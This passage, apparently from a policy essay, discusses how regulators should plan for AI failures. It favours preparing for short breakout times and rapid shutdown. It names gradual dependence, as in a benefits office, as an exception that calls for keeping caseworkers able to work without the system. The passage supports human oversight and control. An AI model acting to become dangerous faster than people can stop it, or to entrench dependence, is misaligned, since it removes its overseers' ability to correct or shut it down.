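If regulators have to choose, they should usually prepare for short breakout times first. Engineers who can stop a system within an hour can also stop one that takes a month to become dangerous, but a committee that needs a month to act would be too late for a fast failure. The main exception is gradual dependence, as in the benefits office, because shutting the AI system off helps little once nobody can do the work without it. The office needs a rule that some caseworkers regularly do the work without the system, and it has to adopt that rule while it still employs people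 who can train them.
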